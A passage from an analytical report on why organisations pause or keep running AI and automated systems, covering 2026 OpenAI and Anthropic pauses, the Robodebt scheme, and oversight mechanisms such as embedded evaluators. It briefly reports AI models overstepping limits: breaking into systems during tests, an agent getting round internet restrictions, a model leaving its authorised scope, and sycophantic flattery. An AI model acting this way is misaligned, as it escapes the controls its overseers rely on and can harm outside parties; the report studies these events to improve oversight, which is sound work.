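Independent experts welcomed the decision but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope" or "authorisation". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information didn't show how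 likely this model was to cause harm.

OpenAI hadn't published the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, and Jain's statement included no condition for reconsidering the release. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, so a useful condition would also require good results on new tests.

Customers lost nothing that they already had, because GPT-6 Astra remained on sale.

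### Anthropic's delay in November

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic postponed its next model. The company decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security "than we had at that time", so it delayed the start of training by at least six weeks. Anthropic raised the standard and found that it fell short in the same decision, rather than applying a condition set in advance.

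According to Scripps News, the company used the time to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. UNN reports that it also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week delay.

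Critics doubted that the delay could be checked. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of early training and planned to use its computing power for the later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody at the company would probably expose a false claim this public.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors in its stock market filing of 26 October. The blogger accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. New versions of Fable and Mythos still came out on 9 November, during the delay.

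Anthropic could remove much of this doubt. It agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. Evaluators with employee-level access could confirm the planned date, the new date and the work done in between.

### The stops compared

| Stop | What set it off | Written beforehand? | Who decided | What stopped, and what went on | How long, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
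| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A government order, after a report of a jailbreak | No | The Commerce Department set the limits; Anthropic disabled both models to comply | Both models, for everyone; other Claude models went on | 19 days for Fable 5; new safeguards and an agreement with the government |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model, by 20 July | Failures that its tests had missed | None known | OpenAI | Staff access to one model | Limited access returned after new tests, more monitoring and more control for users |
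| OpenAI's research runs, July | The Hugging Face incident | None known | OpenAI | Runs that could execute code or reach the internet; products went on | Varied; each run had to meet new controls |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, July and August | The Hugging Face incident, Astra and rapid progress | Partly | OpenAI | Training of the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run; smaller runs and products went on | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run; stronger safeguards |
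| Astra, August | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Yes, in the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Work that fell short of stricter security rules; other Astra work went on | Varied; each workload had to meet the rules |
| Anthropic's tests and training, from 23 July | Break-ins during evaluations | None known | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments; products went on | Several weeks for the training environments |
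| OpenAI's frontier work, September | An agent got round internet restrictions | For the single run, probably; for the wider pause, none published | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models; products went on | 6 to 11 days; repairs and red-teaming |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within scope | Only an unpublished "bar" | OpenAI | One release; GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale | No end date or restart condition given |
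| Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic raised its own standard | No; set together with the delay | Anthropic | Early training, and general release of new frontier models; existing models stayed on sale | At least six weeks; longer if Anthropic is not satisfied |

### Rules, incidents and orders

Only one of the nine stops, the slowdown of Astra in August, clearly followed a trigger that the company had published in advance. Five followed an incident or an unexpected failure, counting OpenAI's two-week training pause, which had several causes. One followed an order, and two followed a company's judgement that a model or its protections weren't good enough. OpenAI's measures in July and August overlapped, and counting the last three as one stop would reduce the total to seven, but the Astra rule would still be the only clear written trigger.

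Most thresholds in the companies' frameworks concern what a model can do, which partly explains this result. The five incident-driven stops concerned what models had done or a safeguard that had failed. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity could not have triggered the September pause, because Astra had already reached that level and OpenAI had decided to continue under stricter controls. A company could cover such cases by adding an incident trigger, such as an automatic pause of all similar runs whenever an agent reaches a network that was supposed to be inaccessible to it.

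A written rule also doesn't guarantee a prompt stop. In September, OpenAI had an automatic stop and a time limit for human decisions, but the affected run continued for hours. In July, apparently without a published trigger, the company immediately paused a whole category of research. Staff may find it easier to act after a public disaster than after an alert that only they have seen.

Only the June order removed models that customers were already using. Every stop that a company chose for itself affected internal work or an unreleased model. The models on sale may have been safe enough to leave running, or companies may stop internal work more readily because no customers depend on it. These nine cases aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

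The companies rarely said who made the decision. OpenAI wrote in August that "we" had slowed the pace of scaling, and Amodei also used "we" when describing Anthropic's delay. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra without saying who had made it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety staff stopped these systems on their own authority or had to persuade a chief executive first.

### How much depends on the companies' word

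Most of the details above come from the companies that stopped the systems. Fable 5 is a partial exception, because the government and Anthropic disagreed, and each had a reason to correct the other's account. Only OpenAI reported the cause of its September pause, the repairs and the restart date.

Companies also choose which stops to publicise. A developer that wants to look careful will announce a delay, but it may keep quiet about one that reveals an embarrassing fault. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei discussed the commercial cost only in October, in a social media post, according to Tech Trenches. Incidents can also stay private for months. Google reported in September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test the previous May, according to KTVU.

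The table therefore probably leaves out some stops, especially routine ones, such as a release that fails a test, is repaired, and goes ahead a few days later. Written triggers are most likely to have worked as intended in those cases, so companies may follow their own rules more often than one time in nine.

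## Why institutions keep systems running

A list of shutdowns leaves out the systems that organisations should have stopped but didn't. Those systems are hard to count because an organisation that keeps a harmful system running has little reason to announce it. Researchers have mostly studied systems that organisations gave up and what it took to end them.

### What it takes to end a system

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and found 61 cases. Public bodies had stopped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

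The most common reason for ending a system was official doubt about whether it worked, which contributed to 31 cases. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Many cases had several causes. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge, and operators seldom ended a system without outside pressure.

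Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, followed 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. The owners had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place, and the other 16 were still in use. The researchers divide a campaign into six phases, which can repeat or overlap:

- **Discovery:** people learn that the system exists, or that it does harm.
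- **Diagnosis:** they gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting public records.
- **Dissemination:** they publicise what they have found.
- **Dialogue:** the owner responds, in public, in private or in court.
- **Decision:** the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone.
- **Death:** the owner removes the system and has to deal with its past decisions.

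Owners often began by denying the problem. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, one of the charity's vice-presidents accused her of lying. The vice-president withdrew the accusation after other users objected, and the charity abandoned the chatbot. Publicity could also lead to a quick decision to stop using a system, as in Oregon, which decided to drop a tool for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about possible racial bias in a similar tool.

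Every shutdown that came through a court or regulator enforcing existing law took much longer than a voluntary one, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of AI incidents. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a suspension, withdrawal or similar response. They excluded 52, including cases in which the owner had only changed the system or had later brought it back. In the remaining 91 cases, the owner had abandoned the system, and 77 of those systems were already in use. Ethical concerns, such as bias or surveillance, contributed to 81 of the 91 cases. Cost and other resource limits contributed to four.

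Their survey of people who build AI produced different results. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems and five that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Technical or data problems were factors in 14 of these 17 cases, limited resources in nine and ethical concerns in only three. One of the five was a tool for reading leases. A respondent had warned the client that it might produce false information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

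The contrast probably arises because an incident database collects scandals, while a survey can also reach projects that ended quietly over poor data or lack of money. Organisations seem able to drop a system without a scandal when keeping it is expensive for them.

### Why nobody knows how often systems run on wrongly

To calculate how often organisations wrongly keep systems running, researchers would need to know how many systems organisations should have stopped and how many of those they kept running. None of the three studies provides either number.

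Redden and colleagues collected only systems that somebody had paused or cancelled, so their sample can't show how many others continued. Johnson and colleagues included 16 systems that kept running, but they chose their 40 cases for variety and good documentation, so a different selection could have produced a very different split between systems that stopped and systems that continued. A campaign against a system also doesn't prove that the owner should have stopped it.

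Chappidi and Singh's 91 abandonments are 4.3% of the database, but the remaining 96% aren't all systems that should have ended. Owners repaired some of them, and others may have ended without anyone updating the entry. Survey respondents, who were asked directly, said that five systems should have stopped. That is 29% of the 17 troubled systems and 12.5% of all 40 systems they described. Neither figure means much, because respondents volunteered, chose which systems to report, and judged for themselves what their employer should have done.

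These studies are better evidence of which pressures come before a stop than of why institutions resist them. One case helps explain the resistance because investigators could later read the internal emails and legal advice.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their income. The scheme's central calculation was simple averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme started and why it lasted. The account below draws mainly on her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

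The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. DHS took each person's annual pay from tax records and compared it with the income the person had declared every fortnight. If the figures differed, DHS told the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, or only confirmed the annual figure, the system spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. DHS then demanded repayment for any fortnight in which this average made the benefit look too high.

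Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and truthfully declared no income while on benefits from January to June. Her income averaged over the year's 26 fortnights is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, and would bill her for money she had been entitled to.

The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. DHS had long used tax records to find suspicious files, but its staff investigated those files by hand, about 20,000 a year. From September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of the people the online system had dealt with.

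### The warnings

Officials and ministers received warnings about averaging both before the scheme began and throughout its life.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law; policy staff said the debts might be wrong | DSS | DHS went on developing the scheme |
| February 2015 | A briefing said that the scheme would need a change in the law | The ministers for social services and human services | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March said no new law was necessary and didn't mention averaging |
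| December 2016 | The main body for welfare charities wrote that averaging produced false debts | The minister for human services | Ministers defended the scheme |
| January 2017 | A DHS lawyer called the arguments for averaging "weak" and urged advice from the government's own solicitor | A senior DHS lawyer | The first such advice in Holmes's overview dates from March 2019 |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancelled debts because an average couldn't prove them | DHS | It reworked those cases and kept averaging |
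| August 2018 | An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | DSS | It never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for one woman's debt | DHS | It recalculated her debt as zero and sought higher advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt | DHS | The government stopped relying on them in November |

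The two departments often failed to share what they knew. The lawyers' magazine LSJ reports that Holmes found no evidence that DSS had passed its 2014 legal advice to DHS at the time. DHS still knew the conclusion, because its own briefing in February 2015 said the law would have to change. According to SBS, DHS consulted lawyers three times that year without explicitly asking whether averaging was lawful. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* recounts that DSS also kept the 2018 draft from DHS, and that DHS then waited six weeks before showing DSS the Solicitor-General's advice.

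Junior staff had doubts too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, was uneasy in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers, policy staff or outsiders. A director shared her concern but felt he had no time to delay.

### Why the scheme lasted until 2019

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Making averaging lawful would have meant changing the rules for benefits people had already received, and Holmes thought Parliament and the public would certainly have opposed this. Leaving averaging out of the Cabinet proposal avoided the question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS official, had intentionally misled DSS staff while the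 proposal was being prepared.

The best opportunity to end the scheme came in January 2017. Newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS paused the online system that month to fix problems with how the system treated people, but the repairs left averaging in place. Nobody had to show that the debts were lawful before the system resumed.

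The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, was examining the scheme at the time. DSS gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court decision. DSS withheld the 2014 advice until he pressed for it, then falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the scheme to deal with the problem. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system reflected the law, and ministers and officials cited his report against their critics from then on.

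The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the four other people whom Holmes had referred to it, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It didn't refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court. Its inquiry covered only certain events and one legal definition of corruption, so being cleared doesn't mean that someone acted well. But the dishonesty of two officials doesn't fully explain four years of debts, since many other people saw a warning and left it to somebody else.

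Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. Tribunal decisions had applied to one person at a time, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so DHS could correct a single debt and carry on, but a federal judge could rule on averaging itself. DHS tried to end the first case by cutting the applicant's debt to zero. By then the case had already prompted government solicitors to look at the law, and their doubts led to the request to the Solicitor-General. The government settled the second case, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

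The Australian Government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion in other debts. According to its figures, DHS carried out about 220,000 Robodebt reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so ending the scheme in January 2017, after the first crisis, would have prevented roughly four-fifths of them. Not every review led to a false debt, but each one required somebody to account for old earnings.

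### When other people bear the harm

The government expected Robodebt to save it money, while people on benefits had to find old payslips, pay false debts and deal with debt collectors. The Department of Human Services left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters because each call would take up staff time.

Under the earlier rule, if a fault is nine times as bad as a needless stop, the organisation should stop the system once the probability of a fault reaches 10%. If the organisation counts only a tenth of the harm because the rest falls on outsiders, the fault appears only 0.9 times as bad as the stop, and the threshold rises to 1/1.9, or about 53%. A manager who sincerely follows the rule would then keep the system running until a fault was more likely than not.

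Compensation could correct this, but owners rarely pay it. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner neither paid for past harm nor reconsidered the system's old decisions. After a court ruled against Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, the state paid $460,000 to three people. Hundreds of others whose care the state had cut received nothing, and the algorithm's supplier didn't have to contribute.

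### Commitment that grows with failure

People often put more into a course of action they chose when it starts to fail, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to decide which of two company divisions should receive research money. Some then learned that their choice had done badly. When they had another $20 million to divide, they gave the failing division about $13 million on average. Students who had taken over the same failure from somebody else gave it about $9 million.

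The students were spending imaginary money, and some may have thought that a struggling division needed more help. But the result suggests that the person who approved a system is a poor choice to decide whether to shut it down.

Robodebt's finances fit the same pattern. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, and it became clear that the scheme would never save what the government had promised. DHS hired the consultants PwC to help with the problems but never took delivery of their critical report. According to extracts from Holmes's report published on the blog North Coast Voices, the minister in charge, Stuart Robert, defended averaging in public in 2019 despite his "strong personal view" that it miscalculated debts.

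Escalation also makes a mistake harder to admit. Every false debt that DHS collected in 2018 added to the refunds the government would owe if it stopped the system in 2019.

### Users, staff and other systems

A system gets harder to stop as more people and processes come to depend on it. Johnson and colleagues found that owners gave up stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms built into public services. When courts ruled against systems that decided who qualified for care, officials had to scramble to set up a new process and train people to do the assessments.

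Users can also become attached to a product. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so restoring it didn't reverse a safety decision. But the episode shows how quickly a company may give in to users who are attached to a model. Their attachment is hard to interpret because an April update had made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update. If users miss a model partly because it flattered them, strong demand for its return may be a symptom of the problem that justified stopping it.

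OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which would be 100,000 people if 100 million used ChatGPT that day. Some users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. The previous August, it had given them no warning and no time to try the replacement. It could easily have provided both, and not doing so made that removal harder to sustain.

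### Rivals who would go on

A developer may believe that stopping would achieve nothing because its competitors would continue. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument is somewhat persuasive when the danger comes from a whole industry, since a rival's model could do the same damage.

The argument is weaker for a deployer, because much of the harm from its system falls on its own customers or residents. When the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, its maker still had contracts with dozens of other cities. A month later the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept selling. The police department's decision ended the software's use on people in Los Angeles, though it didn't protect people in the other cities.

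Competition also can't fully explain this reluctance. Australia's DHS had no competitor in collecting welfare debts, and its scheme still ran for four years.

### Fear of admitting liability

Stopping a system can look like an admission of fault. On the day the Australian government announced that it would stop using income averaging, people with Robodebts began a class action against the government. Six months later the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of the case, and soon afterwards the government announced refunds.

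An official who feared that stopping Robodebt would lead to expensive claims would therefore have been right. It is harder to establish whether this fear kept the system running. The best evidence comes from the first court case, where DHS could have defended averaging and obtained a ruling but instead reduced the debt to zero in the hope that the case would end.

Legal caution can limit what an organisation allows itself to know. Clayton Utz's advice stayed in draft, and PwC's report was never delivered. Leaving documents unfinished lets managers say that the question is still open. This didn't protect the government, because the debts grew in the meantime.

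### Small breaches and divided responsibility

An organisation can get used to breaking its own rules if nothing terrible happens the first few times. In her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable to engineers and managers, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died.

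DHS treated its tribunal defeats in much the same way. It should have referred them to DSS, which could have appealed if it thought the tribunal was wrong. Instead, DHS obtained other evidence for the person who had complained, kept averaging everyone else's income, and after enough of these cases came to treat losing as routine.

No single defeat looked like a reason to end the scheme, and it was nobody's job to consider the defeats together. DHS ran the system, DSS was responsible for the policy, and each could assume that the other had checked the law. The Ombudsman relied on what the departments told him, and ministers relied on the Ombudsman. A warning could reach all of these offices without anyone feeling responsible for stopping the scheme.

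Private organisations have the same gap. Most of Chappidi and Singh's respondents knew of no formal process at any level of their organisation for deciding whether to build a system. If an organisation has never decided who may reject a project, it will probably find it even harder to decide who may end one.

### The case for keeping a system on

Reluctance to shut down a system is sometimes justified. Chappidi and Singh point out that giving up a well-designed system can be a loss if it offers real benefits and its only problems are practical. Alarms are also often false. In the earlier example, a monitor raised eleven false alerts for every real one. An operator who shut the system down at every alarm would soon make the service unreliable.

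The fallback may be worse than the faulty system, or may no longer exist. The charity behind the chatbot Tessa had recently fired its helpline staff, so it couldn't simply send people back to human advisers when Tessa failed.

Repair can also be enough. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After independent researchers found serious flaws in the model, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different definition of what it was predicting, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its analysis of applicants' faces and kept the rest of the product. These repairs changed or removed the part that critics objected to, unlike DHS's repairs in early 2017. But no repair would satisfy someone who objects to a system's purpose.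 Making a surveillance camera more accurate, for example, doesn't address an objection to surveillance.

Switching off the benefits agency's tool entirely could do more harm than the fault. Suppose wrong refusals have doubled to 4%, or 120 of the agency's 3,000 weekly claims. Its ten spare caseworkers can decide only 1,050 claims a week by hand. Without the tool, 1,950 families would get no decision in the first week, and after four weeks 7,800 would be waiting.

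The agency's milder measure would work better: send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. If the tool refuses one claim in five, six caseworkers could check all 600 weekly refusals before any letter goes out. The other four could start reviewing past refusals. A manager who decides against stopping the tool entirely for this reason is being careful, provided that the checks start.

### Telling caution from resistance

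A careful manager and an obstructive one can sound alike to an outsider, since both ask for more evidence and warn about disruption. Their answers to four questions better distinguish them.

| Question | Justified caution | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| What finding would make you stop? | A specific result, with a date by which it will be available | "More evidence", with no amount or date |
| Who is looking for it? | Somebody with access to the system and no stake in the answer | Nobody, or the person who approved the system |
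| Whom would a stop hurt? | Identified people, with an estimate of how many and how badly | Mainly the organisation's budget or reputation |
| What have you changed in the meantime? | A milder measure already limits the harm | Nothing that affects the suspected fault |

The benefits agency's manager passes if she checks every refusal, sets a deadline for finding the cause and has somebody outside her team look for it. If three months later she is still waiting for a better sample and has no checks in place, her case belongs in the right-hand column.

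DHS would have failed in early 2017. It paused the online system but didn't change its use of averaging. Stopping would have hurt hardly anyone outside the government, since the people receiving the letters gained nothing from them. DHS could also have fallen back on its old manual reviews. It could have kept comparing tax records and stopped raising debts based on averages alone, as the government did nearly three years later.

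The first question needs a follow-up, because a manager can name a finding that will never arrive. According to North Coast Voices, an official who briefed Robert in 2019 believed that the minister had called legal advice merely an opinion until a court declared the law, although nobody made a record of the meeting. DHS had already tried to end the first court case before a judge could rule. A court ruling is a clear condition, and waiting for one can sound like respect for the law, but a manager who names any condition for stopping should also have to show that the organisation isn't preventing it from being met.

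## Making a stop more likely

Some of the officials who worked on Robodebt had doubts from the start, but none of them could stop it. An organisation can give more people the power to stop a system, agree on limits before anyone has a reputation at stake, involve outsiders, or arrange with its competitors to stop together. Most of the evidence for these arrangements comes from outside AI.

### The Andon cord

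A Toyota worker who notices a fault pulls the Andon cord, which lights a signal above the production line and brings a team leader to help. If they fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line keeps moving. Otherwise the line stops by default, and nobody has to prove that the fault is serious. Many pulls don't interrupt production.

The cord addresses divided responsibility by letting the person who sees a problem act on it without persuading anyone else. Former workers at General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, recall that the line was never supposed to stop, so they let faulty cars go by for somebody else to repair. After Toyota began managing the plant in 1984 as a joint venture, many of the same workers pulled the cord and built much better cars. Toyota also changed their training, job security and relations with managers, so the cord doesn't explain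 all of the improvement.

Amazon gave a version of the cord to its customer-service staff. If customers keep complaining about a product, an agent can take it off sale until somebody finds the cause. Agents hear about faults early, and other products stay on sale.

People are less likely to stop a system if doing so is expensive or gets them into trouble. A junior engineer with the power to shut down a model used by millions would probably hesitate, even with clear written permission. It is more realistic to let that engineer stop a single training run or feature, and have a senior person on duty decide on anything larger.

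### Deciders and people who raise alarms

The senior person who decides whether to shut the system down should not be someone who approved it or answers for its revenue. Choosing someone new may not be enough, since even the students in Staw's experiment who had inherited a failing division gave it nearly half the money. Someone with no revenue target can also be powerless if the chief executive controls their job and budget. A company could require the board's consent to dismiss the decision-maker, and a written explanation whenever somebody overrules them.

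Staff who raise an alarm also need protection. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear could keep warnings from reaching anyone, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

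California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to one would have to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

### An error budget for harm

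Software companies use error budgets to settle some arguments about stopping before the arguments begin. An error budget, an idea that Google's engineers popularised, is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may fail 0.1% of the time, or 43.2 minutes in thirty days.

Suppose the service fails for 30 minutes in the first week, leaving 13.2 minutes. A second failure of 15 minutes uses up the rest, and the team then freezes all releases except urgent repairs until the earlier failures drop out of the 30-day window. Developers usually want to release quickly and operations staff want stability, but both accepted the budget before they knew whose release it would delay. Most of the evidence that this works comes from companies describing their own practice, and a manager who keeps granting exceptions can make the freeze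 meaningless.

An equivalent for harmful outputs needs a unit of harm, because a rude reply shouldn't count as much as a lost home. The benefits agency could count family-days, the number of wrongly refused families multiplied by the days each waits for a correction. A tool that decides 3,000 claims a week and wrongly refuses 2% of them affects 240 families in four weeks. If caseworkers correct each refusal in three days, the total is 720 family-days.

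A budget of 1,000 family-days would give the agency some room for a bad week. If the error rate doubled, the budget would run out in just under three weeks. It would also run out within the four weeks if the tool's accuracy stayed the same but corrections slowed to five days, and a count of errors alone would not show this. The agency would have to estimate the total from its weekly recheck of 500 decisions, counting each wrong refusal in the sample as six. Complaints would be a poor substitute because many families never complain.

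When the budget runs out, the agency should send every refusal to a caseworker and allow no changes to the tool except repairs, rather than copy the freeze. Freezing releases protects users when a new release threatens a working service, but if the version already running is doing the harm, a freeze keeps it in place.

Software teams also treat an unused budget as permission to take more risks, which is sensible when the budget covers minutes of downtime but hard to defend when families' rent is at stake. The budget would have to be zero for harm that nobody can undo, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. It would then work like an ordinary trigger, with a single incident enough to stop the system.

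### Evaluators inside the companies

Everyone in the arrangements described so far works for the organisation. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer and examine how it trains, tests and uses its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An early warning also comes before customers depend on the model, when a stop is least disruptive.

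Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Its six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

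Only METR has these terms. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need the company's approval before they publish. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consultancy it already runs a joint business group with, to act as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against significant business ties of this kind in an open letter.

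On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

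Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

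Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to an NPR report in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx's argument is stronger, because OpenAI can offer what Altman promised without an industry standard, and Anthropic had offered METR something close to it a month earlier.

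Outsiders find faults that companies miss. METR reported in March that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The later review at OpenAI had a similar result. But there are few evaluators and an enormous number of records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

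Nothing in these published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Those examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to end a dangerous practice, while METR can only tell Anthropic and the public what it found. The public may also find out late. METR did not publish its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report until 20 October and 5 November.

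Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company could give the findings more influence without letting evaluators shut systems down themselves. For example, it could promise to pause a run two days after an evaluator's written warning unless a named executive had published a reason for continuing or sent one to the board.

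### Audit laws and the White House accord

Evaluators who rely on voluntary access can lose it if a company changes its mind. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this weakness by providing for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. California's legislature passed two related bills in 2026. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence, and SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks. OpenAI backed both while they awaited the governor's decision (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company had not previously endorsed some of the California bills, but changed its position because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

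Audits make someone responsible for checking the system. They work better for finding slow decline and missing procedures than for catching sudden danger, because an annual audit can come eleven months after a safeguard fails.

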